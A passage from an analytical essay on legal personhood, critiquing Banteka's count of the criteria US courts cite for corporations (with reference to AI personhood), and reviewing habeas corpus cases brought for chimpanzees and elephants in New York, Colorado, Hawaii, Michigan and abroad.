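Cohen wanted judges to admit that they were creating property and to ask whether it was a good idea, but he did not think they had to stop. They could ask, for example, whether there are enough attractive words for all sellers, and whether trade names help shoppers choose well or help sellers pass off worse goods under a trusted name. Taft's point about suing 400,000 miners one by one answers a question of this kind.

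### Refusals that cite refusals

One could also argue in reverse that only legal persons can sue and this entity can't sue, so it isn't a legal person. Unlike the original argument, this one is invalid. Only adults can vote in most elections, but a foreigner who can't vote may still be an adult. To make the argument valid, a court would have to add that every legal person can sue, and it would still have to explain how it knows that this entity can't.

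Courts often refuse to recognize a new kind of legal person because no court has done so before. The English judges who refused to let Gwyneth Bebb become a solicitor reasoned in much this way, relying on the fact that women had never been attorneys. But that was largely because men had kept them out. Each refusal adds to the tradition that the next court cites, just as the word in Cohen's example stays worthless because courts don't protect it.

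Following an earlier refusal isn't always circular, however. In *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO v. R. H. Bouligny, Inc* (1965), a U.S. Supreme Court case, a North Carolina company had sued the steelworkers' union for defamation during a campaign to unionise its workers. The union wanted a federal court to hear the case, partly because it feared local jurors would be prejudiced. It argued that it was a citizen of Pennsylvania, where it said it had its principal place of business. But under *Chapman v. Barney* (1889), an unincorporated association had only its members' citizenship, and some of the union's members lived in North Carolina.

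Justice Fortas accepted that the critics of *Chapman* had a strong case. They argued that many unions work just like corporations, and that it was unfair to treat unions differently for lack of what he called "a birth certificate". The Court followed *Chapman* anyway. Fortas explained that if unions were citizens, somebody would have to decide which state each belonged to and how to treat its local branches, and he thought Congress was better placed to do this.

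This reasoning isn't circular, though a reader may find it too cautious. It relies on an earlier decision and on a view about which branch of government should change the rule. Neither shows that *Chapman* was right, and Fortas did not say that it was. Repeated refusals become a problem when later courts treat their number as proof that the excluded party lacks something. If twenty judges refuse a claim and nineteen of them only cite the one before, only the first judge has given reasoning to assess.

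### Recognising what already exists

Defenders of the courts can reply that judges were recognizing organizations that already operated. The miners' union collected dues, called strikes and kept a treasury before the Supreme Court ruled that it could be sued. If these facts support the ruling, the court reasoned from facts outside the law, and its reasoning was not circular.

This reply works well for *Coronado*, except that some of the facts depend on the law more than they seem to. When Taft says that the union borrows money, a lawyer who denies that it is a legal person can answer that its officers borrow money on behalf of the members. Calling the union the borrower already treats it as something that can owe a debt. The same lawyer can't so easily explain away the strike fund or the officers' power to direct thousands of people.

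Even so, activity alone doesn't justify recognition. A smuggling gang may have a treasury, a chain of command and a reputation for paying its suppliers, but no judge would let it sue a customer for an unpaid delivery. Courts need a further reason, and in *Coronado* it was that the victims would otherwise get nothing. Cohen mocked the idea that courts merely recognise "a preexistent Something", but he also said that they create property out of social facts, commercial customs and popular moral beliefs. A union's power and wealth are such facts, but a court still has to explain why it draws one legal conclusion from them rather than another.

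The reply also favours bodies, such as unions and trading partnerships, that can do business first and get legal recognition later. Someone whom the law keeps out of business altogether has no record of doing business to show, and that was roughly Bebb's position.

### From one right to all of them

A lawyer can avoid circular reasoning and still infer too much. Suppose a statute allows a certain kind of association to sue. The lawyer concludes that the association is a legal person, and then that it can own land, make contracts and claim constitutional rights, since legal persons can do these things. The statute supports only the first of these conclusions.

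The mistake comes from using "legal person" in two ways. If it means anything with at least one legal right or power of its own, then whatever can sue is a legal person, but it may have no other rights. If it means something with all the capacities of a company, then some things that are not legal persons can also sue. In *Chapman*, the Supreme Court refused to treat a joint-stock company as a citizen even though New York had given it the capacity to sue. Stone later explained that being a unit "for purposes of suit alone" was a legal personality "too incomplete" for citizenship.

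It is more reasonable to argue from many capacities to one more, as Stone did in *Russell*. The *sociedad* was so much like a corporation under Puerto Rican law that he saw no adequate reason to treat it differently in federal court. The strength of this argument from similarity depends on whether the similarities matter to the question at hand. The steelworkers made a comparable argument in 1965 and lost, although Fortas did not deny the resemblance. He distinguished *Russell* because Puerto Rico's codes had consistently treated the *sociedad* as a juridical person. He also noted that *Russell* had reduced the number of cases federal courts could hear, whereas the union's position would increase it.

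An entity can lack one of a person's usual rights and still have others. The steelworkers' union was not a citizen of any state, so the defamation case went back to North Carolina's courts, where the company had sued the union in its own name.

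## Which criteria do US courts cite for corporations and other artificial entities?

*Coronado* and *Russell* are only two judgments, and a critic could find others with less careful reasoning. *Artificially Intelligent Persons* (Banteka, 2021) counts the criteria that US courts have cited since 1809 when deciding whether an artificial entity is a legal person. It appears to be the only such count.

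Banteka, a law professor, asked whether AI systems could qualify as legal persons. Several scholars had proposed this so that someone injured by a self-driving car, for example, could hold the AI system itself liable. They disagreed about which qualities a system would need, but they often named autonomy, intelligence and awareness. Banteka compared these qualities with the reasons judges give.

### The criteria scholars propose

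Autonomy here means roughly the ability to act and learn without human control. A parking camera has almost none, while a car that could drive anywhere a human can would have a lot. Scholars connect autonomy with liability because it is harder to blame a programmer or an owner for behavior the machine learned on its own.

Intelligence is harder to define. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter compared definitions from across the cognitive sciences and concluded that intelligence measures how well an agent can achieve goals in a wide range of environments. By this definition, a machine can be more or less intelligent. The philosopher John Searle thought that real intelligence also requires understanding. He argued that a person could follow a rulebook to process Chinese text correctly without understanding a word of it.

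Banteka uses "awareness" to mean knowing what one is doing, which is different from intending the result. She borrows an example from the American judge Richard Posner, in which railroad managers know that their trains will kill some people at crossings every year, but don't want this to happen and spend nothing to bring it about. She doubts that awareness can be a condition of legal personhood, because people who are asleep or in a coma are still legal persons.

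### How Banteka chose and coded the cases

Banteka first searched for decisions that used the term "legal person" and mentioned corporations or companies. She then searched for "legal person" with "artificial entities", leaving out cases about fetuses and abortion because courts used different factors for biological beings. She separately examined decisions from before 1947, the year she gives for the Dictionary Act. Under this act, "person" in federal laws includes corporations, associations, partnerships and several similar bodies. Finally, she searched for "juridical persons" and "juridical entities" until she stopped finding new cases.

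This left 53 decisions. Banteka read what each one said about the legal basis for treating something as a person, and gave each basis a short label. She merged labels that meant the same thing but kept some that applied to only one case, and ended with 32. Many name a legal capacity, such as owning property, making contracts or owing debts. Several concern legislation, and a few describe the entity itself, such as its ability to exist forever. None of the 32 refers to intelligence or awareness. A decision can have several labels, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

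### What the courts cited

Courts most often cited a statute that made the entity a legal person, in 25 of the 53 decisions (47%). The right to sue and be sued came second, at 40% according to Banteka. That would be 21 decisions, but her notes and her figures for each type of court add up to only 20. In eight decisions (15%), the court considered whether a statute covered the entity by implication. Three (6%) referred to the entity's similarity to natural persons, and one (2%) to its autonomy.

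| Court | Decisions | Conferred by statute | Can sue and be sued | Other leading criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Supreme Court | 10 | 5 (50%) | 4 (40%) | Citizenship and constitutional rights, 2 each |
| Federal courts of appeals | 8 | 4 (50%) | 2 (25%) | Implied by statute, 3 |
| Federal district courts | 14 | 5 (36%) | 7 (50%) | Can make contracts, 3 |
| State supreme courts | 9 | 3 (33%) | 3 (33%) | Five criteria, 2 each |
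| Lower state courts | 12 | 8 (67%) | 4 (33%) | Made up of individuals, rights and duties, independent unit, 3 each |
| All courts | 53 | 25 (47%) | 20 (38%) | Implied by statute, 8 |

Lower state courts cited statutes twice as often as they cited the right to sue, while federal district courts cited the right to sue more often. These differences should be treated with caution because a single decision changes the percentage for the courts of appeals by more than 12 points. Two more appeals decisions citing the right to sue would have brought those courts level with the district courts.

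Although the list has 32 criteria, 40 of the 53 decisions cite at least one of the three most common. Banteka's notes name the decisions behind each of the leading criteria, and some decisions appear under more than one. Seven of the eight decisions about implied coverage are also among the 25 that cite a statute directly.

The three decisions that mention a similarity to natural persons don't seem to be about human-like minds. In 1875, Virginia's highest court reasoned that a law covered corporations if it put them in the same position as natural persons. Colorado's highest court read "person" in a statute as including artificial persons because the statute did not say otherwise. The third, the US Supreme Court's *Pembina* decision, concerned a tax on a mining company.

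Courts can use the word "autonomous" differently from scholars of AI, in a sense that doesn't require a mind. In *Roberts v. Sewerage and Water Board of New Orleans* (1994), a police officer sued the city's water board after driving his patrol car into an open manhole on a flooded street. The lower courts threw out his claim, reasoning that workers' compensation was his only remedy. The Supreme Court of Louisiana disagreed, because the officer worked for the city and the board was a separate legal entity. It called the board "autonomous or self-governing" because the board had its own revenue, hired its own staff and ran its own operations.

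### Is the entity made up of people?

The most important criterion in Banteka's argument about AI is whether an entity is made up of individuals. She quotes *Hobby Lobby* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court said that the law treats corporations as persons to protect human beings, because a corporation is only a form of organisation that people use to achieve their ends. An AI system has developers, owners and users, but it isn't made up of them the way a partnership is made up of partners. If courts recognise companies for the sake of the people in them, they can't recognise an AI system on the same ground.

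A New York appeals court used similar reasoning in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery* (2017), a habeas corpus case about two captive chimpanzees. The chimpanzees' lawyers argued that if a corporation can be a person, a person doesn't have to be human. The court replied that the law protects a corporation's property because that property really belongs to the shareholders. A court could easily give the same reply to a lawyer acting for an AI system.

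By Banteka's own figures, this criterion was fairly rare, appearing in between four and seven of the 53 cases. She nevertheless describes it as a trend across all the cases, especially in state courts and federal district courts. She lists it for one Supreme Court decision, three decisions from lower state courts and none from the federal courts of appeals. It is not among the leading criteria she lists for federal district courts or state supreme courts, so at most two district court decisions and one state supreme court decision can have cited it.

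The three decisions from lower state courts are also weak evidence of a general rule about artificial entities. Two of them are about chimpanzees, even though the study tried to leave out biological beings. In one, according to Famous Trials' *Transcript* of the hearing, the judge held that she had to follow an earlier ruling about another chimpanzee, so she did not decide the question independently. The third is a Louisiana insurance case. According to Banteka's note on it, the court reasoned that a juridical person's personality is separate from that of its members, which is almost the opposite of saying that a legal person is the sum of its members.

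In other places, the study probably undercounts. In *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining and Milling Company v. Pennsylvania* (1888), the US Supreme Court said that the word "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment undoubtedly includes private corporations. In the next sentence, it described corporations as "merely associations of individuals united for a special purpose". That looks like a clear example of the criterion, but Banteka instead lists the case under similarity to natural persons, based on an earlier passage about the privileges a state gives to the people who form a corporation.

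### A losing lawyer's argument

The oldest decision in the sample is the U.S. Supreme Court's 1809 ruling in *Bank of the United States v. Deveaux*, in which the Bank sued over money seized for a Georgia tax. Banteka finds five criteria in it: the right to sue, citizenship, constitutional rights, legal accountability and perpetual existence. She cites page 73 of the published report for all five, but Chief Justice Marshall's opinion begins on page 84.

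Law reports of that period often printed the lawyers' arguments before the judgment. The words Banteka relies on match those of P. B. Key, who represented the tax collector and lost, in the longer text of *Deveaux* on OpenJurist. Key argued that a corporation "never dies", can't commit treason or a felony, and can't be a citizen because it owes no allegiance to a state.

Marshall let the Bank sue because he held that the Court could "look to the character of the individuals who compose the corporation". If Banteka had coded his opinion instead, she would have counted *Deveaux* as a case about whether an entity is made up of individuals. Adding *Deveaux* and *Pembina* would raise the count for this criterion from one to three of the ten Supreme Court decisions. It would then be the third most common criterion in that court, and would give Banteka's argument about AI more support than her own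 figures do.

The article's summary of its results contains smaller mistakes. It says similarity to a natural person came up in 25% of the decisions from the federal courts of appeals, which would be two out of eight. The detailed breakdown lists none for those courts, and all three such decisions in the sample come from the US Supreme Court or state supreme courts. Banteka may have been thinking of the state supreme courts, where the figure is 22%. The summary also says about a third of the Supreme Court decisions discuss the right to sue, but the breakdown gives four out of ten.

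The top two criteria stay the same despite these errors, but the figures for the rarer criteria are hard to rely on, since adding or removing two decisions can double or halve a figure. Banteka says she checked several times that she had applied the labels consistently, but she doesn't report whether a second person coded the cases independently and got the same results.

### Mentioning a criterion is not the same as relying on it

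Banteka counted how often courts discussed each criterion, not how much it affected the outcome. In *Pembina*, Pennsylvania charged a mining company based in Colorado $250 for keeping an office in Philadelphia. The Supreme Court accepted that the company was a person entitled to the equal protection of the laws, but upheld the charge because a state could set conditions for letting in companies from other states. In the count, this decision has the same weight as one that depended entirely on whether something was a person.

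The labels also combine reasons for personhood with its consequences. In *Lafayette City Council v. Bowen*, a Louisiana city council sued the mayor to stop him from using city funds to pay his legal expenses in another lawsuit. The courts held that the council was not a juridical person and therefore couldn't sue. Banteka lists the case under the right to sue and be sued, but the courts treated the council's inability to sue as a consequence of its lack of personhood, not as evidence for it. Her notes describe three other Louisiana decisions as similarly holding that only a juridical person can sue. So at least four of the 20 decisions under this label reason from personhood to the right to sue.

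Banteka uses how often courts cite the right to sue as evidence of the circularity problem. Some judges may well reason in a circle, but her figure of 40% doesn't measure how many do, because it also includes decisions that reason in the other direction and decisions like *Russell*, where a statute had already granted the right.

### Cases the searches missed

Banteka's list leaves out important decisions, although she describes it as exhaustive. Her notes name all ten Supreme Court cases on the list, and *Coronado*, in which the Court had to decide whether a union could be sued in its own name, is not among them. Taft's opinion in that case used the phrase "artificial persons", which was not one of her search terms. The steelworkers' case of 1965 and *Chapman v. Barney* are also missing.

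At least nine of the 53 decisions, on the other hand, come from state or federal courts in Louisiana, probably because the state's civil code uses the term "juridical person". Several of them concern whether some part of local government, such as a police department or a city council, is separate from the rest of it. According to one sentence in *Roberts*, an entity's creator, size, shape and label don't settle this question. That sentence matches four of Banteka's 32 criteria, so an eighth of the list may come from it.

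The sample also contains very few cases in which anyone had a reason to discuss minds. When the question is whether a railroad company can be sued, neither side gains anything by arguing about whether it is intelligent. If judges in such cases rarely mention awareness, that shows only that they could decide the cases without considering it, not how they would treat an entity whose claim to be a person depended on having a mind.

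The chimpanzee cases are the exception. In *Lavery*, lawyers argued from mental abilities, and the court discussed at some length expert evidence that chimpanzees plan, use tools, count and sometimes deceive one another. It did not dispute the evidence but rejected the argument, holding that such abilities don't enable a chimpanzee to bear legal duties or answer for its actions. Banteka's labels for the case don't record this argument because they cover only the criteria the court relied on.

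### Banteka's two conclusions

Banteka first concludes that the courts' approach to legal personhood is more varied than many people have assumed, and that it does not support legal personhood for AI systems. The courts did use many different criteria, but some of the variety is only in the wording. To show that similar cases get different treatment, she compares a New York decision from 1952 with a Connecticut one from 1985. Both mention owning property, and suing and being sued. The New York decision also mentions making contracts and constitutional rights, while the Connecticut one mentions making transactions and perpetual existence. Making contracts is very close to making transactions. The courts were also answering different questions in different cases. Whether a police officer can sue a water board and whether a mining company is entitled to equal protection may reasonably depend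 on different facts.

She is right that the decisions don't support legal personhood for AI systems, since no court in the sample had to rule on one, but they don't count very strongly against it. The best evidence against it is the reasoning about members in *Hobby Lobby*, *Pembina* and *Lavery*, and even this may not apply to every artificial person. The thirteen people on New Orleans's water board don't own it, and its debts are not really theirs. When the court in *Roberts* decided that the board was a separate legal entity, it looked at what the law allowed the board to do.

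She also concludes that these findings prevent courts from making AI systems legal persons and should make legislators hesitate to do so. "Prevent" is too strong, because a count of the reasons judges have given does not bind other judges. Still, about half of the decisions cite a statute, and the Dictionary Act's list of artificial persons includes only organisations. A judge who wanted to recognise an AI system without new legislation would have little precedent to cite, so the data give some support to the prediction that courts will refuse.

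They give almost no support to the advice for legislators. Whether a legislature should make AI systems legal persons depends largely on the consequences, such as whether injured people would get compensation or manufacturers would escape paying it. Banteka deliberately left such consequences out of her study. A legislature that passed such a law would also satisfy the criterion that courts in her sample cited most often.

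## Why have courts refused personhood to chimpanzees and elephants?

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American nonprofit that works only on legal rights for animals, has centred its lawsuits on animals' minds for more than a decade. This differs from suits against unions or water boards, where nobody needs to ask whether the defendant has a mind. The group files habeas corpus petitions for captive chimpanzees and elephants, supports the petitions with scientists' sworn statements about how the animals think, and asks judges to order the animals moved to a sanctuary. Judges have mostly accepted the science, but no American court has freed an animal this way.

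Judges have given several reasons for refusing, often in the same opinion, and a stated reason doesn't always decide the case. One way to check whether it did is to ask if the animal would have won had that reason been false.

### Tommy the chimpanzee and the duties test

The first petitions were for two chimpanzees in New York State, Tommy, who lived in a small cage on a used-trailer lot in Gloversville, and Kiko, who lived in a cage in a cement storefront in Niagara Falls. *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026), by a retired judge of the state's highest court, recounts that the petitioners argued that holding chimpanzees at all was unlawful because they are autonomous beings. The petitioners did not allege cruelty or ask for better care. The trial courts refused because only a "person" can seek a writ of habeas corpus.

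In 2014, in the first of two cases called *Lavery*, an appeals court in Albany ruled against Tommy, a chimpanzee, for two reasons. The first was that nobody had ever considered an animal a person for the purposes of habeas corpus. As in Gwyneth Bebb's case, this means only that nobody had succeeded before. The second was that chimpanzees, unlike human beings, "cannot bear any legal duties" or answer for their actions, which the court thought made it inappropriate to give them legal rights. Unlike the first reason, this one depends on a condition that somebody can check.

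The Albany court's reasoning depended on the claim that whoever holds rights must also be able to owe duties. This doesn't follow from Hohfeld's pairing of rights with duties. If Tommy had a right not to live in a cage, his owner would have the matching duty, and Tommy would need no duties of his own. Gray's definition supports the claim only on its stricter reading.

Newborn babies and adults in a coma can't obey a law or answer for breaking one. Yet, as Fahey wrote in 2018, nobody would think it improper to seek a writ of habeas corpus for one's infant child or a parent with dementia. If the duties test applies to each individual, it excludes these people as well as Tommy the chimpanzee.

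### Do humans bear duties collectively?

New York's courts have tied personhood to the capacity to bear legal duties, which they attribute to humans as a group. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Breheny*, a 2022 decision about an elephant, Chief Judge DiFiore wrote that the human species can accept legal duties, while animals cannot, "neither individually nor collectively". On this view, a baby qualifies for personhood because it belongs to a species whose members can generally bear duties.

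This gives the right answer for babies, but when a rule depends on an ability, courts normally ask whether the individual has it. No court would hold a six-year-old to a promise to buy a car just because humans in general can make contracts.

The answer also depends on which group the court picks. Tommy was a chimpanzee, but he was also a great ape, a family that includes humans. Because there are billions of humans and far fewer other great apes, most great apes can bear legal duties. If it is enough to belong to a group whose members can mostly bear duties, Tommy met the test. A judge can reply that species is the group that matters, but needs a reason other than the members' ability to bear duties, since most great apes have that ability too.

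A better defence of limiting personhood to humans is that a rule covering every human being protects the most vulnerable ones. Under such a rule, no judge has to test a disabled man's reasoning before deciding whether he may challenge his detention. DiFiore made a related point when she objected that the dissenters' tests of intelligence could never be used on humans. This is a strong argument for including all humans automatically, but it doesn't justify including only humans, since a court could keep that rule and add elephants to it.

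Some judges have tied the duties test to a social contract, in which people give up some freedom in exchange for the protection of the law. Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting in *Breheny*, answered that babies and profoundly disabled adults never agree to such a contract, and that the theory doesn't let other members of their species agree for them. He thought the court had confused those who can confer rights with those who can hold them, since humans can give rights to elephants even though elephants can't give rights to humans. Humans have already made it a crime to capture a bald eagle without a permit, which on Wilson's view gives the eagle a right.

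Wilson was less convincing when he suggested that animals do bear responsibilities. His examples were dogs that guard livestock and Happy, the elephant in the case, who knew not to trample her keepers. But the Albany judges had legal accountability in mind, and even a reliable sheepdog cannot be held to account in court.

Suppose scientists had found that Tommy, unlike other chimpanzees, could understand a simple law and accept a penalty for breaking it. He would qualify for personhood under the individual test but not under the collective test, because chimpanzees in general can't do this. The courts adopted the collective test so that babies would still count as persons, but that test makes the outcome depend on species.

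### Fahey's concurrence

The Nonhuman Rights Project filed new petitions for Tommy and Kiko and lost again in 2017, in the second *Lavery* case. In 2018 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, declined to hear an appeal. Fahey agreed with that result but wrote separately to dispute the lower courts' reasoning. Apart from the point about infants, he objected that they had denied the chimpanzees a hearing for "nothing more than" not being human. Smith, who runs a centre on human exceptionalism, quotes that passage with disapproval in *Another “Elephants Are Persons” Lawsuit Goes to a State Supreme Court*. Smith regards the litigation as radical and its comparisons with slavery as ludicrous.

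Fahey would ask about the being's own nature, particularly its autonomy and capacity for self-determination. In *Breheny*, the elephant experts defined an autonomous being as one that directs its behaviour through an internal cognitive process instead of responding by reflex.

If autonomy is the only ground for personhood, it also faces the infant objection, since a person in a coma directs no behaviour. Fahey can avoid this by treating autonomy and being human as separate grounds, each sufficient. That protects everyone the present law protects, but it keeps species as a ground and adds autonomy, so someone still has to explain why each is enough.

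### Happy the elephant

Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for more than forty years when her case reached the Court of Appeals. The zoo had one other elephant, Patty, and kept the two apart because they were hostile to each other. The Nonhuman Rights Project did not dispute that the zoo complied with every law on elephant care, and its experts described elephants in general without commenting on Happy's circumstances. The zoo's chief veterinarian said that moving Happy would cause her substantial stress and put her health at risk. The court ruled against Happy, who has since died, by five votes to two.

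DiFiore, writing for the majority, accepted that elephants are intelligent, have long memories and feel empathy. But she held that none of this mattered, since the writ protects humans "because they are humans" with liberty rights that the law recognises. Judge Jenny Rivera, the other dissenter, thought this explained nothing. She took the majority to be saying that animals can't use the writ because they aren't human, and that humans can because they aren't animals, according to *The legal fight to #FreeHappy and the importance of dissent*, a summary by Davis, one of the organisation's lawyers.

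The majority's reasoning isn't quite circular. "The writ is for humans, and Happy is not human" is a valid argument whose first premise doesn't rest on its conclusion, but it lacks a reason for that premise. DiFiore supported the premise with the writ's history, laws under which people own animals, and the fact that no court had ever decided otherwise. Wilson replied that courts in England and New York had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, whom the law also treated as property, so being owned doesn't rule out the writ. DiFiore called the comparison "odious". She could add that enslaved people were human, but that distinguishes the cases only by relying on species again.

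The majority also rejected the comparison with corporations. DiFiore cited *Pembina*, the mining company's case, for the idea that humans act through corporations, and said that corporations accept duties in exchange for their rights. She added that corporations can't use habeas corpus because nobody can hold one in custody. Legal personhood therefore doesn't guarantee access to the writ, and enslaved people sometimes had access to it without most of a legal person's rights. Wilson concluded that the court should have asked whether the law should give an elephant this one protection, rather than whether Happy is a "person", as someone who accepts the emptiness objection would.

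### Pigs, pets and the flood of petitions

Much of the majority opinion concerns what would happen if Happy won. DiFiore predicted an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society", with risks to property rights, farming and medical research. She argued that a ruling for Happy would also call into question pet ownership and the use of service animals. Judges would have no clear standard for choosing which species qualify, and owners would have to defend themselves in court. She asked about dogs, cows, pigs and chickens, and noted that farmers routinely confine some of them in far worse conditions than Happy's.

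Wilson answered that a judge would decide each petition separately, weighing the value of confinement to the captor and society against the harm to the animal. A ruling for one human prisoner likewise doesn't release the others. Wilson wrote that whatever rights Happy had would not show what rights his own dog had.

Wilson was probably right that a victory for Happy would not have freed farm animals. Judges using his test could find that society gains more from raising pigs than from exhibiting an elephant. But the majority was also worried about the cost of the hearings, and even a pig farmer who was sure to win would have to hire a lawyer. Another difficulty with Wilson's test, as DiFiore noted, is that habeas corpus is for deciding whether a confinement is legal, not whether it is worthwhile. Wilson replied that courts had historically used the writ against detentions that were lawful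 but unjust.

The majority also gave a reason unrelated to species. In New York, habeas corpus is generally for those entitled to immediate release, and the petition asked to move Happy from a zoo to a sanctuary. In dissent, Wilson pointed out that courts had used the writ to move children from one guardian to another, and Rivera cited a New York precedent on transfers. Whoever is right, the majority's argument would apply equally to a human who wanted a transfer, so it can't show that an elephant is not a person.

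Finally, the majority told animal advocates to take their case to the legislature, and cited the abortion case *Byrn* for the view that it is not for courts to extend personhood beyond living humans. Yet DiFiore acknowledged that courts, not the legislature, ultimately define the scope of the writ, and that legislation can't curtail it. These positions are compatible, because a court can have a power and still think lawmakers would use it better, as Justice Fortas did when the steelworkers asked for citizenship. But because the court has the power, deferring is a choice it needs to defend. Wilson observed that the judges who freed enslaved people could also have left the matter to legislatures.

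The majority's rule that habeas corpus is only for humans would have defeated Happy's case even if a ruling for her had threatened no farm, laboratory or pet owner. It is less clear that the judges would then have defended the rule so firmly. Common-law courts can revise their own rules, and the opinion's most detailed argument against revising this one concerns the consequences of doing so.

### The word "person" in Colorado and Hawaii

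Later courts have avoided these arguments. In January 2025, the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6 to 0 against five African elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. The state's habeas corpus statute covers any "person", and the court held that this word excludes animals, "no matter how cognitively, psychologically, or socially sophisticated they may be", according to Colorado Lawyer's *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society* (2025).

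The statute doesn't define "person". Merrill's *Elephants denied ‘personhood’ must sue to leave Colorado zoo* reports that Justice Maria Berkenkotter turned to the word's ordinary meaning and to a definition elsewhere in Colorado law, which lists individuals, corporations, estates, governments and other legal entities. That definition leaves out animals, but it also includes corporations, which makes it an odd guide to a statute that the court read as covering only human beings. Berkenkotter's better argument was that including animals would be a "monumental change", and that legislators would have said so if they had wanted one.

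This reasoning depends on what Colorado's legislators probably meant, and they are unlikely to have had elephants in mind. The court also considered the older common-law writ and found no support for the elephants' case in it. It noted that the organisation's argument relied mainly on one concurrence and two dissents from other cases.

Hawaii's Intermediate Court of Appeals relied even more heavily on the statute in a case about Mari and Vaigai, two Asian elephants at the Honolulu Zoo. In January 2026, Judge Hiraoka held in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. City and County of Honolulu* that the plain meaning of "person" doesn't include animals. He cited a 1980 decision in which a man charged with theft argued that he was protecting a dolphin, and the court refused to count the dolphin as "any other person".

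The Nonhuman Rights Project argued that "person" in the statute was "merely a placeholder with no substantive meaning", which is close to the emptiness objection. Hiraoka replied that courts must give every word in a statute some effect. That rule is sound, but it doesn't settle who counts as a person, because the word would still have some effect if it covered elephants, since it would exclude objects such as chairs.

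In New York, the majority and the dissenting judges agreed that the word "person" in the state's statute controlled only the procedure, so it did not decide the case. Hawaii's appeals court held that the statute had replaced the common-law writ, so there the word largely decided the outcome. Two of the three Hawaii judges added in a concurrence that they might sympathise with Mari and Vaigai but could not ignore the legislature, which had already passed laws against cruelty to animals and could pass more.

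Of all the refusals, Colorado's and Hawaii's are the most plausibly based on deference to lawmakers. If either legislature amended its statute to say that "person" includes elephants, that state's courts would lose their main reason for refusing. Hiraoka added a fallback argument that the common-law writ was also only for humans, citing a Michigan ruling issued three months earlier.

### Michigan's chimpanzees

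The Michigan ruling, *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC*, concerned seven chimpanzees at a private roadside zoo in Wallace, on the state's Upper Peninsula. The complaint alleged that the animals lacked enough company and year-round outdoor space (Ackerman, 2025). The trial court rejected the complaint without a hearing, and in October 2025 the state's Court of Appeals unanimously agreed that chimpanzees are not persons.

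The court drew on William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who divided persons into natural ones, made by God, and artificial ones, made by law. He classed animals as property, citing the passage in Genesis that gives mankind dominion over every living thing. The court also used Blackstone's and the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's accounts of the social contract to argue that a chimpanzee can't give up part of its liberty in exchange for the protection of the law. It said that an exception for intelligent animals "has no natural stopping point" (quoted in the Daily Press' *Court*, 2025).

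Blackstone is a reasonable source for what lawyers once believed, but a poor guide to whether the law should stay the same. The Court of Appeals thought that only the Michigan Supreme Court could make so large a change, and on 17 July 2026 that court declined to hear the case. In its order in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026), the court said only that the justices were not persuaded to review the questions. No Michigan court with the power to change the rule has therefore explained why it should stay.

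In her dissent, Justice Elizabeth Welch doubted that an eighteenth-century reading of Genesis was a sound basis for Michigan law. She repeated the infant objection, that the appeals court's logic would exclude people who can't make decisions because of age or infirmity. She also relied on a brief by the philosophers Gary Comstock, Peter Singer and Adam Lerner, who argue that no classical social contract theorist derived basic rights from the ability to bear duties. Locke and Rousseau thought people had natural rights before governments existed. According to the brief, even Hobbes realised that his reasoning left out many humans.

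The court received the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Motion for Reconsideration* (2026) on 6 August. Courts rarely grant such requests, as WKAR's *MI Supreme Court denies appeal on behalf of chimps in UP zoo* (2026) notes.

### An alien before Hawaii's Supreme Court

The Hawaii Supreme Court agreed to review the case of the elephants Mari and Vaigai in its *Order Accepting Application for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), signed on 10 June. It heard argument on 9 November and had not ruled by early December. Angarone (2026), in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*, reports that the elephants' lawyer asked the justices to declare them eligible for a hearing on whether they can leave their 1.5-acre enclosure. A victory would therefore not immediately move them to a sanctuary.

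The justices mostly asked how far habeas corpus would extend. Justice Sabrina McKenna worried about a "slippery slope" and said the court would need "reasonable parameters", according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*. She asked whether the writ would stop at mammals or extend to octopuses, reptiles and insects, according to Antena 3's *Elefanții Mari si Vaigai au ajuns la Curtea Supremă*. Justice Todd Eddins asked whether an intelligent alien like the Great Gazoo, from the cartoon *The Flintstones*, could use habeas corpus if humans held it captive.

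The question is useful because two criteria that give the same answer for every creature now on Earth would give different answers for an alien.

| Claimant | Human? | Can bear duties itself? | Belongs to a species that can? | Autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn baby | Yes | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Adult in a permanent coma | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Elephant | No | No | No | Yes |
| Intelligent alien | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

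A judge who would refuse to hear the alien's case treats being human as the requirement. A judge who would hear it can still refuse the elephants because their species can't bear duties, but can no longer say that habeas corpus is for humans because they are humans. No single ground in the table covers both the elephant and the patient in a coma, so anyone who wants to protect both has to accept at least two separate grounds, as Fahey's approach does.

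### Courts that said yes

Courts abroad have sometimes ruled for the animal. In November 2016 a court in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee in a zoo, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. The judge, María Alejandra Mauricio, used the civil-law distinction between having rights and being able to exercise them, reasoning that great apes, like young children, have rights but need somebody else to exercise them. In Kurki's terms, Cecilia was a passive legal person. This reasoning turns the infant objection into an argument for animal personhood, because the law already provides for people who have rights but can't bear duties.

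Cecilia's victory evidently did not cause the disruption that the majority on New York's highest court feared, since Argentina still has an enormous beef industry. This is weak evidence, though, because a trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts the way a ruling by New York's highest court would.

In May 2020, Chief Justice Athar Minallah of Pakistan's Islamabad High Court ordered an elephant moved from a zoo to a sanctuary. He and a Harvard law professor have since urged Hawaii's justices to let the case of the elephants Mari and Vaigai proceed. In *Why captive elephants deserve their day in court* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), they argue that state judges made the common law and have a responsibility to adapt it to new knowledge. They see the writ of habeas corpus as simply a way to ask a captor, "By what right do you hold this being?"

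According to Merrill, the Colorado trial judge found that even if the elephants could bring a petition, their lawyers had not shown that the zoo was violating any legal standard.

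## Is personhood assigned arbitrarily among ships, idols, rivers and human beings?

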